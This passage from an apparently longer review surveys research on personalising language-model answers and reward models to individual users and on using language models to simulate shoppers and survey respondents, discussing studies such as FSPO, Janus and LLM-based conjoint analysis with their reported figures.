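*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on two datasets that record who made each choice. Reddit TL;DR contains the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, and Cai and colleagues kept the 40 labellers who had judged at least 50 pairs. In PRISM, people talk with language models and choose between their answers. This dataset provided 1,287 people, who had about six conversations each.

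Cai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on comparisons from half of the people, then tested it on held-out comparisons from both halves. The model was almost as accurate for new people as for those in its training data. On Reddit TL;DR, it predicted 67.8 per cent of choices correctly for each group. On PRISM, it scored 64.3 per cent for the people in its training data and 64.2 per cent for the others.

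A model can pass this test and still serve many people badly. Suppose 60 people in every 100 always want short answers and the other 40 always want long ones. A shared reward model learns to score short answers higher, and it predicts 60 per cent of choices correctly in any new group with the same mixture. Its accuracy transfers perfectly, but it is wrong about every choice made by people who want long answers.

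### How much people differ

An accuracy of 64 per cent on PRISM doesn't measure how much people disagree, because each participant judged different conversations. Some of the errors may come from inconsistent choices or a weak reward model. Measuring disagreement directly requires many people to judge the same pairs of responses.

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, did this for app screens instead of text. Language models generated four versions of each of 100 screens, and 20 people judged the same 600 pairs. On average, two people agreed on 62.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72 per cent, but was only 54 to 57 per cent for screens such as logins and media players.

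People's mild preferences matched the majority's choice 66.9 per cent of the time and their strong ones 77.7 per cent, or about 70 per cent overall. A shared model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore be wrong about 30 per cent of the time, however much data it had.

Much of the disagreement seems to reflect stable tastes. Thirteen of the participants later explained their choices on the 106 most evenly split pairs. They were free to change their choices but kept 92.7 per cent of them, though seeing their earlier answers may have encouraged this. Their reasons also recurred, so someone who cared more about readability than polish in one set of screens usually did so in another. A personalised model needs this consistency to predict a person's later choices from a few earlier ones.

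The participants were volunteers with varied design experience, recruited from a mailing list and online platforms. Their judgements can't show how much people in different countries disagree, or how much people disagree about written answers.

### Learning to read a person's choices

Singh and colleagues' few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) fine-tunes a model to adapt to people who gave no training data. It treats each user as a separate task and uses pairwise comparisons to train the model to learn such tasks quickly from the prompt. Spectrum Tuning does much the same with survey answers and other personal data.

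Each training step picks one user and draws a few of that user's comparisons at random, usually four or eight. These go into the prompt, with the question, both answers and the user's choice. The step then draws another comparison by the same user and adds its question to the end of the prompt. Only this held-out comparison counts towards the loss, which is the IPO loss with a new definition of *d*:

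$$d(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid C_u, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid C_u, x)}$$

Here *C_u* stands for the comparisons in the prompt.

Suppose one training user always picks the shorter answer and another always picks the longer one. Making short answers more likely lowers the loss for the first user but raises it for the second, so the model can do well on both only by using the comparisons in the prompt. Each time training returns to a user, it draws a new set of comparisons, which makes it harder for the model to succeed by memorising a particular prompt.

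A prompt with eight comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user, because each comparison is a choice between two options. Two people who made the same choices on the same eight pairs would be treated identically, even if their other preferences differed.

### Invented users

FSPO needs data from many users who have each judged several pairs. Singh and colleagues found no suitable public dataset, so they had language models generate 1.378 million examples, including those for testing. Some were about reviews by users who were positive or negative, and concise or wordy, and others were about explanations for people with different levels of education. The largest set of users was 1,500 invented people of different ages, genders and regions, who asked general questions.

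The answers had to differ enough for a choice to be informative. For the general questions, a model listed several viewpoints and then wrote an answer from each. When an invented user asked how to learn to cook a delicious meal, one answer might recommend online videos and another a cooking class.

Each simulated user's choices also had to be consistent. If a user's description didn't mention food, a model labelling the pairs might choose vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. GPT-4o therefore checked whether the description determined each choice. If it didn't, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice next time. Real people's preferences haven't been made consistent in this way, so they are probably harder to predict.

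Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on these data. GPT-4o then compared its answers with those of the unmodified model, using each user's description to decide which one that user would prefer. FSPO won 87 per cent of comparisons on average across the three areas. These are the win rates for the 1,500 invented people, on held-out users and questions:

| Method | Win rate against the unmodified model |
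|---|---|
| Eight comparisons in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 63.2% |
| IPO on everyone's pooled choices | 72.4% |
| FSPO with one comparison in the prompt | 65.7% |
| FSPO with two | 69.3% |
| FSPO with four | 72.1% |
| FSPO with eight | 82.6% |
| FSPO that first writes a description of the user | 90.3% |
| The unmodified model, given the user's true description | 90.9% |

Much of the gain required no knowledge of the individual. Ordinary IPO, which gives every user the same kind of answer, reached 72.4 per cent. FSPO needed four comparisons to match that and eight to do clearly better. If the Bradley–Terry formula held for these models, FSPO with eight comparisons would beat ordinary IPO about 64 per cent of the time. Personalisation would still help, but much less than FSPO's 82.6 per cent suggests.

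The version that first writes a description of the user did nearly as well as a model given the true description. Its descriptions could still miss important facts. One invented user was a 53-year-old woman with a popular travel blog. The model described someone who valued nature, human connection and personal growth, and suggested volunteering in community gardens and wildlife reserves. It never mentioned the blog, and it mentioned travel only as an interest in alternative holidays.

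### Real users

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, split evenly by gender and continent. Each person made nine choices, which went into FSPO's prompt. They then chose between FSPO's answer and another model's on 11 further questions. The questions were requests for harmless recommendations, so the results provide little evidence about politics or moral values.

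FSPO won 68.2 per cent of comparisons with the unmodified model and 72.3 per cent with an SFT model trained on the same synthetic data, or about 70 per cent overall. The researchers matched the answers in length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so differences in these don't explain the result.

However, the study did not compare FSPO with ordinary IPO. On the invented users, IPO beat the unmodified model 72.4 per cent of the time without any personal information, more than FSPO's 68.2 per cent with real people. The human result could therefore reflect answers that were better in general rather than better suited to each person. A stronger test would show participants answers based on someone else's nine choices. If they liked those just as much, the personal information would have contributed nothing.

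Singh and colleagues also trained and tested FSPO on PRISM, where it predicted 82.8 per cent of held-out choices for new users, compared with 61.7 per cent for ordinary IPO. Other methods' published scores for new users on this dataset are much lower, between about 59 and 65 per cent, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence that real people's choices are predictable from a few examples. Researchers may have divided the data differently. For instance, the task would be much easier if comparisons from one conversation appeared both in the prompt and in the test. Three later studies of personalised reward models, discussed below, did not test FSPO, so the difference remains unexplained.

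### Reward models with personal weights

Another approach is to personalise the reward model, which can then choose among several answers or guide further training. Many such methods give every user the same set of basic scoring functions but different weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here *φ_k* is a scoring function and *w_{u,k}* is its weight for user *u*. If one function measured brevity and another plain wording, the weights would be the points *a* and *b* that a user gives to the shorter and the plainer answer. In practice the model learns its own functions, which may not correspond to anything easy to name.

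Cai and colleagues use two functions and train the starting weights that all new users share. Suppose these weights are 0.5 each for brevity and plainness, and a new user picks a longer, plain answer over a short, technical one. The plain answer scores one unit lower on brevity and one unit higher on plainness, so the two totals are equal and the model gave this choice a probability of 50 per cent. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to 0 for brevity and 1 for plainness, which raises the predicted probability of the same choice in a similar pair to 73 per cent.

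During training, the method adjusts the weights for each user in this way, then checks them on the user's other comparisons. It uses the errors to improve both the scoring functions and the starting weights, so that a few comparisons will be enough to adjust the weights for a new user. This is a form of meta-learning.

Cai and colleagues also give more weight in training to users whom the model predicts badly. On PRISM, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new users was 37.9 per cent with this change and 37.2 per cent without it. Luck alone could produce a similar figure, so these users may not have unusual tastes. If a model had a 65 per cent chance of predicting each choice correctly, and each user supplied ten test comparisons, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth would average about 37 per cent.

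A few comparisons can leave a person's tastes uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into the model. Each comparison gives an estimate of the user's tastes with a margin of error, and the method combines these estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. With four equally uncertain comparisons, the margin of error is half what it is with one. The model then compares the user with a set of preference types learned from everybody, and gives most weight to the closest.

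If those types disagree about a pair of answers, the model moves its prediction towards 50 per cent:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where *m* is the weighted average of the reward gaps under each type, *v* is their variance, and π is the ordinary number 3.14. Suppose that a user seems equally close to two types, one of which favours A by three points and the other B by one. The average gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73 per cent chance that the user picks A. The variance is 4, which lowers this to 65 per cent.

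On PRISM, this reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On one version of Reddit TL;DR, the gap grew slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 points.

Data on each user's choices is scarce, but unrated answers are plentiful. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a personalised reward model to guess which unrated answers each user would like, and trains on the confident guesses. Ordinary comparisons don't support such guesses because they determine only the difference between the two scores in a pair, so a score of 5 may be good for one question and bad for another. *PerSPL* adds a penalty that keeps the average score of each pair near zero, which makes scores comparable across questions.

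### How much personalisation adds

Each of the three studies kept some users out of the main training, but these users still supplied some comparisons before the test. The table shows how often each study's own method predicted their other choices, compared with a reward model that makes the same predictions for every user.

| Study and dataset | Users | One model for everyone | Personalised model |
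|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | Real | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Cai and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | Real | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Lee, Kweon and colleagues, PRISM | Real | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Lee, Kweon and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | Real | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Lee, Kweon and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Simulated | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | Real | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Real | 78.1% | 81.0% |

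For real people, the gains from personalisation are mostly between one and three points, and even these may overstate its benefit. Cai and colleagues got their best scores by building on a newer pretrained reward model, while most of the methods they compared it with used an older one. With the older model, their gain falls from 1.0 to 0.7 points on PRISM and from 1.8 to 1.2 on Reddit TL;DR.

The largest gain for real people was in Xu and colleagues' test on Reddit TL;DR, where personalisation raised the score from 64.3 to 70.1 per cent. Much of this 5.8-point gain comes from a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues followed Cai and colleagues' procedure on the same data, but the single model for all users scored 67.8 per cent in the earlier study. Against that baseline, the gain would be 2.3 points. The 3.5-point difference between the two baselines is larger than most of the gains from personalisation.

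Several methods did little or no better than a single reward model for everyone. Cai and colleagues tested five earlier approaches on new PRISM users, one of them in two versions. The best beat the single model by 0.3 points, and the others equalled it or did worse. When Xu and colleagues tried Cai and colleagues' method on votes from Chatbot Arena, it scored 77.2 per cent for new users, compared with 78.1 per cent for the single model. That test had only 19 new users, so the difference could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign of a benefit.

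Personalisation can also fail specifically on new people. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, an earlier method called PReF correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices for users in its training data and 81.1 per cent for other users. The shared model, which makes the same predictions for everyone, scored over 90 per cent for both groups. A test on familiar users alone would have favoured PReF, although its predictions for new users were much worse than the shared model's.

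The simulated users are easier to predict because a formula determines their choices. Real choices also depend on mood, attention and the particular question, so no model is likely to reach 95 per cent on them. The gains might be small because people agree on most pairs, because they choose inconsistently, or because the models extract too little from each comparison. None of the three studies asked people to judge the same pairs twice, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

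### More comparisons from each person

If the main problem is a lack of personal data, more comparisons should help a lot. Increasing the number of comparisons from one to eight raised FSPO's win rate by 17 points among Singh and colleagues' invented users. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy for new users rose with the number of comparisons with every method they tested this way.

Other results are less encouraging. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from each new simulated user from 10 to 50, their model's accuracy rose only from 65.5 to 66.0 per cent, and Cai and colleagues' method scored 64.7 per cent with either number. Their unrated answers didn't make up for the lack of personal data either, raising accuracy for new users by between 0 and 0.6 points across four tests compared with the same model trained only on rated comparisons.

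The choice of comparisons may matter more than their number. If the shorter answer in every pair is also the plainer one, the comparisons can't show whether a person prefers short answers or plain ones. Peng and colleagues' method for app screens chooses each question based on earlier answers and needs only eight. It treats a new person as a mixture of the 20 original participants, and each answer gives more weight to the participants who chose similarly. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds similar pairs in the original data and adds up the participants' choices using these weights.

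### Describing the person in words

A new user can also say what they want. This works only if the model can follow descriptions unlike any in its training. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, suspected that open models were bad at this because developers had trained them with one generic system message (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request), such as "You are a helpful assistant".

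The researchers took 66,000 requests and had GPT-4 Turbo invent three users for each, which produced 197,000 system messages. Each message described a user's preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For a request to compare the lengths of two strings in Python, one message described a learner who knew the basics and wanted to see several solutions. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote an answer to suit each message. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on these answers and called the resulting model Janus.

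The test of Janus used 921 new system messages. Human judges rated its answer better than GPT-4's, or equally good, in 66.4 per cent of cases, and did so in 75.2 per cent against Mistral's own fine-tuned model. But the judges followed written criteria for each case rather than their own tastes, so the test shows how well a model satisfies a description of someone's preferences, which is only part of satisfying that person.

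A further experiment separated the effect of the system messages from that of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored each version from 1 to 5 on the new messages:

| Training data for Mistral 7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generally helpful answers, no system messages | 3.88 |
| Generally helpful answers, one standard system message | 3.87 |
| Answers written for varied users, no system messages | 4.01 |
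| Answers written for varied users, with their system messages | 4.17 |

Nearly half of the improvement came from the answers alone, before the model had learned to connect them with a description. GPT-4 Turbo wrote those answers and judged the results, so some of this gain may reflect its style.

Removing the system message at test time also lowered Janus's score only slightly. Without the message, the model had no information about the user beyond the request, yet it still satisfied most of the criteria written for that user. The benchmark must therefore measure general quality to a large extent. When Janus answered the same request under three different system messages, its answers overlapped less in wording than those of GPT-4 Turbo or Mistral's fine-tuned model, which is better evidence that it adapts to descriptions of the user.

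Descriptions are almost certain to work well for invented people, because their preferences come from the description. That is why the true description gave the highest win rate in Singh and colleagues' test. Real people may not know what they like until they see the alternatives. A written profile in the prompt didn't help for the returning PRISM participants in Kirk and colleagues' study, and Peng and colleagues found that people's choices can be a better guide than their own words. In Peng and colleagues' final study, 12 new participants described their preferences for app screens and made a few comparisons. They preferred the screens selected using their comparisons to those generated from their descriptions.

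## A test on shoppers: new features, new products and new customer groups

A company planning a new laptop wants to know what buyers would pay for its features, but often has only old surveys about other laptops. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) tested whether a language model could supply the missing data by predicting what people would choose.

In April 2024 they ran five surveys about toothpaste, laptops and tablets, with about 300 American adults in each. Every participant made 12 choices. Each time they saw two products with different brands, prices and features, picked one, and said whether they would buy it. Market researchers call this method conjoint analysis.

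Brand and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each prompt, they told the model that it was a customer taking part in a survey, described two products and asked which, if either, it had bought. They asked about every possible pair of products, usually 50 or 150 times each, to get a spread of answers. One laptop survey took almost 3.5 million queries.

### From choices to prices

Conjoint analysis uses people's choices to infer what a feature is worth to them, because people find it hard to name a figure. Models also do badly when asked for numbers directly. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) notes that the models' ratings tend to fall in too narrow a range or skew to one side.

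The analysis gives each product *j* a score *V* and assumes that higher scores attract more buyers. The formula extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options:

$$P(\text{choose } j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}, \qquad V_j = \beta_{\text{price}}\,\text{price}_j + \beta_{\text{fluoride}}\,\text{fluoride}_j + \dots$$

Here "fluoride" is 1 if a toothpaste contains fluoride and 0 if not. Buying nothing is one of the options. The researcher finds the coefficients β that make the recorded choices most probable.

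In a pilot study with an older model, text-davinci-003, the coefficient was 1.647 for fluoride and −0.484 for price. Fluoride therefore raised a toothpaste's score by 1.647, and each extra dollar lowered it by 0.484. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the price increase that exactly cancels the benefit of the feature:

$$\text{WTP} = -\frac{\beta_{\text{feature}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}} = \frac{1.647}{0.484} \approx 3.40 \text{ dollars}$$

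Fong, Guo and Rao had found a WTP of $3.27 in an earlier survey of real people. The pilot's match was worse for deodorant. The model's WTP to avoid aluminium was $0.91, less than half of people's $1.97.

A model can match people's WTP and still get market shares wrong, because the division removes information about how consistent the choices are. If two toothpastes differ only in fluoride and the one with fluoride costs a dollar more, these coefficients imply that 76 per cent of buyers choose it. Doubling both coefficients would leave the WTP at $3.40 but raise that share to 91 per cent.

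### The model before fine-tuning

In the main toothpaste survey, GPT-3.5 Turbo's WTP for fluoride was $8.20, compared with $2.60 for people. Its WTP had been between $4.42 and $4.95 in the simpler pilot survey. Brand and colleagues think that adding flavours and more product pairs changed the model's apparent preferences, although it made little difference to people's.

The model's answers correctly implied a lower willingness to pay (WTP) for cinnamon and strawberry toothpaste than for mint. But they implied a higher WTP for two invented flavours, cucumber and pancake, which people disliked. Pancake lowered people's WTP by about $7. The model's answers seemed to favour new products, and one answer declined both toothpastes, giving a wish to try the new flavours as the reason.

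For laptops, the model's estimates for storage and memory were between 64 and 90 per cent of people's. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites these figures when reviewing the case for simulated consumers. The model's estimates were less accurate for other laptop features. People would pay more for a MacBook than for a Microsoft Surface, but the model gave the MacBook a lower value. People preferred larger screens, while the model's estimates were highest for 13 inches. Its estimate for an invented feature, a built-in projector, was $1,074, about three times people's figure and as much as some of the laptops cost.

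Small changes to the prompt also affected the model's answers. The model favoured whichever product came first, so the researchers varied the order. When they asked "Which laptop, if any, did you purchase?", it almost always said it had bought one. It said it had bought nothing much more often when they asked whether it had bought a laptop and, if so, which one.

### New features for a familiar product

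Brand and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on one complete survey at a time. With 300 participants making 12 choices each, this gave about 3,600 examples, each pairing a question with one person's answer. They tested the model on a second survey of the same product, which had different participants and included the new features.

Most estimates for the old features improved. Willingness to pay for fluoride fell to about the human level, and the model now preferred the MacBook. It still preferred small screens, even though the training data showed that people wanted larger ones.

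The estimates for new features improved too. The projector's value fell from $1,074 to close to people's figure, although no training example had mentioned a projector. The values of cucumber and pancake both became negative, as people's were. The estimate for cucumber was within 30 per cent of people's, but the estimate for pancake was −$2.40, compared with about −$7 for people.

A simple rule could explain the flavour results. People in the training survey preferred mint to both other flavours, so a model that had learned only "people want mint" would rate any new flavour below mint, but couldn't predict how much people would dislike pancake. Its predictions would be enough to steer a company away from pancake toothpaste, but not to compare two unpopular flavours.

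The projector result is harder to explain this way. In a later test with male customers, the projector's value fell from $756 to $176 after fine-tuning, while the value of a gigabyte of memory rose from $11 to $22. If fine-tuning had only made the model more sensitive to price, every WTP would have fallen by the same proportion.

That test also suggests that the close match was fragile. It used the same laptop survey for training but added the customer's income and gender to each prompt. Its estimates of the projector's value were between $169 and $196 for every group tested, whereas men in the human survey valued it at $288 and women at $351.

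### From laptops to tablets

The tablet survey used the same features as the first laptop survey: brand, price, storage, memory and screen size. Before fine-tuning, the model's estimates for storage, memory and screen size were 70 to 312 per cent higher than people's. Fine-tuning on laptops moved its estimates for brand, storage and memory further from people's. The estimate for screen size came closer in dollars, but it now implied a preference for smaller tablets, while people preferred larger ones.

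Brand and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the best tablets in the survey had 8 gigabytes of memory and 256 gigabytes of storage, the same as the worst laptops. These amounts were therefore the lowest in the training data, which had no information on how people value smaller ones. Second, the model's estimates for tablets had been the least accurate to begin with.

One survey of one product may also be too narrow to show which preferences carry over. *MALLES* (2026) trained models on sales data from many product categories. Models trained on all categories, or on similar ones, predicted better than models with only general training data or limited data from the category itself. A company with records for many products may therefore be able to predict preferences for a new one better than these laptop results suggest.

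### Men, women and other customer groups

Before fine-tuning, the model exaggerated the differences between customer groups when the prompt named one. In the first laptop survey, about half of the people bought nothing, whatever their income. The model bought nothing 95 per cent of the time when prompted as a customer earning under $50,000, and 34 per cent of the time when prompted as one earning over $150,000. Its price coefficient for the richest customers was positive, as if they preferred to pay more.

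Fine-tuning with income and gender in the prompts removed the exaggeration, but it also removed most of the real differences. The table shows how much more each group would pay for a MacBook than for a Surface.

| Customer group | People in the training survey | People in the test survey | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −$47 | −$50 | $45 |
| Women | $165 | $249 | $57 |
| Income under $50,000 | $13 | −$53 | $47 |
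| Income over $150,000 | $226 | $204 | $61 |
| Republicans | $42 | −$101 | $68 |
| Democrats | $113 | $309 | $52 |

Political affiliation was a harder test because the training prompts didn't mention it. But the model also failed to learn the difference between men and women, even though the training data contained that difference and the prompts stated gender, so transfer is not the only problem. The human figures for small groups are uncertain, as the two results for Republicans show, but the differences by gender, by politics, and between the highest and lowest incomes were statistically significant in the test survey.

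Brand and colleagues suggest that a model needs less data to learn simple quantities, such as market shares, than to learn WTP, which depends on how choices change with price and features. Fine-tuning did bring the share of customers who bought nothing closer to the human figure. Brand and colleagues expect more data to improve the other results, but for now they advise a company interested in particular groups to train a separate model for each, which requires enough past surveys of every group.

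### How much depends on the model

Brand and colleagues tested three products and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now an old model, so the results might differ with a newer one. They also ran the projector survey on GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Its answers put the projector's value at about $333, close to the figures from people and from the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning was unnecessary for this feature with the better model.

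However, newer or larger models did not always match people more closely. In the first laptop survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku overestimated the MacBook's appeal far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo underestimated it. The human benchmark is also limited, because participants spent no money and were younger, better educated and more likely to be Democrats than Americans in general.

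Brand and colleagues have become more cautious. In their October 2025 abstract, they described the model's WTP estimates as "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". In the version revised in April 2026, they say that the estimates are sometimes comparable, but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed". They now conclude that models should supplement human surveys, not replace them, and that fine-tuning helps most reliably when a company already has survey data on the same type of product and the same population.

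### Past choices in the prompt

A shopping or travel assistant could instead receive a customer's past choices in its prompt. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between hotel rooms in Hong Kong on a user's behalf. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night and differed in features such as the view, free cancellation and access to a club with breakfast and evening cocktails. They calculated each model's willingness to pay from 240 choices.

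They compared the results with an earlier survey of hotel guests, but only to give a sense of scale, since the users were invented and had no real preferences to match. The study therefore measures how a prompt steers a model, not how well the model predicts anyone. These are the WTP figures for club access, in Hong Kong dollars:

| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
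|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 (all guests) |
| Business traveller whose company pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business) |
| Student on a tight budget | −190 | 160 | – | 411 (leisure) |
| Student, with three cheap past choices | 181 | 243 | – | 411 (leisure) |

The figures for business travellers are enormous because the WTP formula divides by the price coefficient, which approaches zero when price barely affects a model's choices. Gemini's HK$92,562 shows how little price affected its choices and is not a precise estimate of the club's value. For the student, Gemini always chose the cheapest room, so its choices contained no information about other features.

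Past choices also had large effects. Three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room multiplied the WTP for club access by 6 to 10. A single example was less reliable, as one clear choice of a cheaper room lowered Llama's and Gemini's figures but raised most of GPT-4o's.

Combining a description with past choices sometimes helped. With the student description alone, Llama appeared to prefer rooms without club access or a harbour view. Adding three cheap past choices made its WTP positive for every feature. But when Reusens and colleagues gave Gemini the business description and three expensive choices, it preferred higher prices in themselves. The examples may justify that reading, because the researchers had generated the rooms at random. The more expensive room wasn't always better, so a user who chose it every time could seem to enjoy paying more.

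The hotel's own wording also affected the models. Removing the mention of breakfast and cocktails roughly halved their WTP for club access. A longer description of the harbour view, which mentioned beautiful boats and sunsets, almost doubled Gemini's WTP for the view and more than quadrupled that of the other two models. A hotel could exploit this to influence an assistant that books rooms for users.

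### Correcting the model with a human sample

If a company can afford a small survey, it can use the results to correct the model's answers. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, developed a method with two steps:

- Put the questions that people answered to the model as well. Then train a small neural network to predict each person's choice from the product features and the model's answer.
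- Ask the model many more questions, use the network to convert its answers into probabilities of human choices, and estimate the coefficients from those.

Suppose that a model says "buy" to 80 per cent of offers. In a human sample, people buy 60 per cent of the products that the model would buy and 20 per cent of those it wouldn't. The corrected estimate is

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.52$$

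or 52 per cent. Simply pooling 100 human answers with 1,000 model answers would give about 77 per cent, and adding more model answers would bring the result closer to 80.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two surveys, one about hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines and one about sports cars. They compared zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts with ten human choices, and fine-tuning on 50 choices. The table shows how GPT-4o's answers changed the average percentage error in the coefficients, compared with using 100 human choices alone. Positive numbers mean a larger error.

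| Method | Vaccines, model answers only | Vaccines, corrected | Cars, model answers only | Cars, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | +22.5 | −8.1 | +453.6 | −8.9 |
| Few-shot prompt | +19.2 | −8.3 | +185.7 | −8.5 |
| Fine-tuning | +11.6 | −9.6 | +234.3 | −12.9 |

Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning both made the model's own answers more accurate, but 100 human choices were still more accurate than the model's answers under any of the three methods. Fine-tuning did best on vaccines, but few-shot prompting did best on cars even though fine-tuning used five times as many choices. After correction, all three methods were more accurate than the human sample alone, and the differences between the methods were much smaller.

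The method saves less human data as the human sample grows. With 100 human choices about vaccines, the fine-tuned model's corrected answers were as accurate as a human survey more than twice as large. With 200 choices, the method saved only about 25 per cent of the human data. For cars, it saved 27 per cent with 100 choices, but there was no clear saving with 200.

Wang and colleagues also excluded people who had refused every vaccine from the vaccine test, because many commercial models have safety rules that prevent them from choosing to refuse one. A model that has to recommend vaccination can't stand in for people who don't want it. Without human data on those people, a correction can't recover a choice that the model never makes.

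The model's answers can be useful even when they are inaccurate. In *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a later method that uses these answers, along with other model output such as its reasoning, to help predict what people will choose. In a vaccine survey, the model predicted only 54 per cent of choices correctly, yet the method halved the error and needed over 75 per cent fewer human answers. Lu and colleagues prove that adding the model's output can't make the estimates less precise than those from human data alone, provided that samples are large and the cases that get human answers are chosen at random. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) combines fine-tuning with a correction, because fine-tuning by itself offers no statistical guarantee about the errors that remain.

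Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, tested correction on a much larger scale, using the delivery choices of tens of thousands of online shoppers. They used 10 per cent of the human data to correct the answers of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small model fine-tuned for the task. The average error fell by about 16.5 percentage points with either model, so the small fine-tuned model did no better than Claude without fine-tuning. Using the answers without correction slightly increased the error.

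In a field experiment, an online shop changed its delivery options in some regions, which lowered the share of same-day orders. Zhang and colleagues fitted their correction on a tenth of the regions and predicted a fall of 0.65 percentage points in the rest. The actual fall was 0.60 points. This tested the correction in new regions, but with the same shop and the same change in delivery options. A correction fitted to laptop buyers would work for tablets only if the model's answers differed from people's in the same way for both products, and a company would need some human choices about tablets to check this.

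## Predicting answers to surveys and experiments

Opinion polls and psychology experiments allow a broader test than shopping surveys because they cover thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers hope to use models to try out questionnaires and compare versions of an experiment before paying participants.

### Asking a model to play a respondent

The simplest method is a persona prompt, a zero-shot prompt that describes a person and tells the model to answer as that person would. The prompt might describe a 29-year-old woman with some college education and somewhat liberal views. A researcher repeats the question with many personas and counts the answers.

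Simmons and Savinov (2024) recount two early findings about this method in *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*. Santurkar and colleagues found that describing a group to ChatGPT brought its answers closer to that group's real ones. The improvement was larger for some groups than for others, and the match was never very close. Bisbee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 personas from the American National Election Studies and had it rate political and social groups from 0 to 100. Its ratings were more extreme than people's and varied less.

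The lack of variation is a problem because people who fit the same description disagree. Jang and colleagues measured this by asking each persona 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, 50 times each. For 57 per cent of the pairs of persona and question, the model gave the same answer every time.

A researcher can avoid the problem by asking the model to estimate a group's percentages directly. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tests current models this way on new polls and expresses their accuracy as the number of real respondents needed for an equally accurate estimate. The best model was as accurate as a sample of 28 respondents on questions pollsters had asked only once, and 75 on recurring questions, where earlier results are presumably a good guide. Assuming that every option is equally popular was equivalent to 4.4 respondents. When opinion is evenly split, a random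 sample of 28 people is typically off by about 9 percentage points, and a sample of 75 by about 6.

Three small open models had trouble giving percentages, so the researchers told them to answer as a member of the group and measured the probability they assigned to each option. Without correction, these probabilities were only as accurate as a sample of 1.3 to 3.9 respondents, which was worse than a uniform guess. The models were overconfident and gave too little probability to non-committal answers.

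More detailed personas can improve predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Park and colleagues built personas from in-depth interviews with 1,000 people. The simulated people reproduced the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if participants repeated 80 per cent of their answers, a model that matched 68 per cent would get this score. But this method requires an interview with a real person for each simulated one.

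### Examples from other questions and other groups

Simmons and Savinov tried adding poll data to GPT-3.5's prompt. They used the ratings that 4,397 people gave to 11 political and social groups, including the two main parties, Muslims, Christians and liberals, in the 2016 and 2020 election studies. They sorted these people into 220 demographic categories by age, race, gender, income, education and party, and treated each category's average ratings as the right answers.

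In the test of transfer to new questions, the model received some of a category's average ratings and filled in the rest. In the test of transfer to new people, it received complete sets of ratings from other categories. In both tests, the average error fell as the prompt included more data.

The benefit was uneven, however. As the prompt revealed more of a category's own ratings, the error on the rest kept falling for non-Hispanic white people, but stayed about the same at first and then rose for non-Hispanic Black people. Examples from other categories also helped more with white people's ratings than with those of other groups.

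Simmons and Savinov suspect that random sampling is partly responsible. About three quarters of the people in the data were non-Hispanic white, and about an eighth each were Black and Hispanic. With eight examples drawn at random, six would be white on average, and about a third of prompts would include no Black respondent. If examples help most when they resemble the target, random selection favours the majority. Researchers could correct this by deliberately choosing examples from each group, but the study didn't test that. The explanation fits less well for the test that used a category's own ratings as examples, because those should be relevant whatever the category's size.

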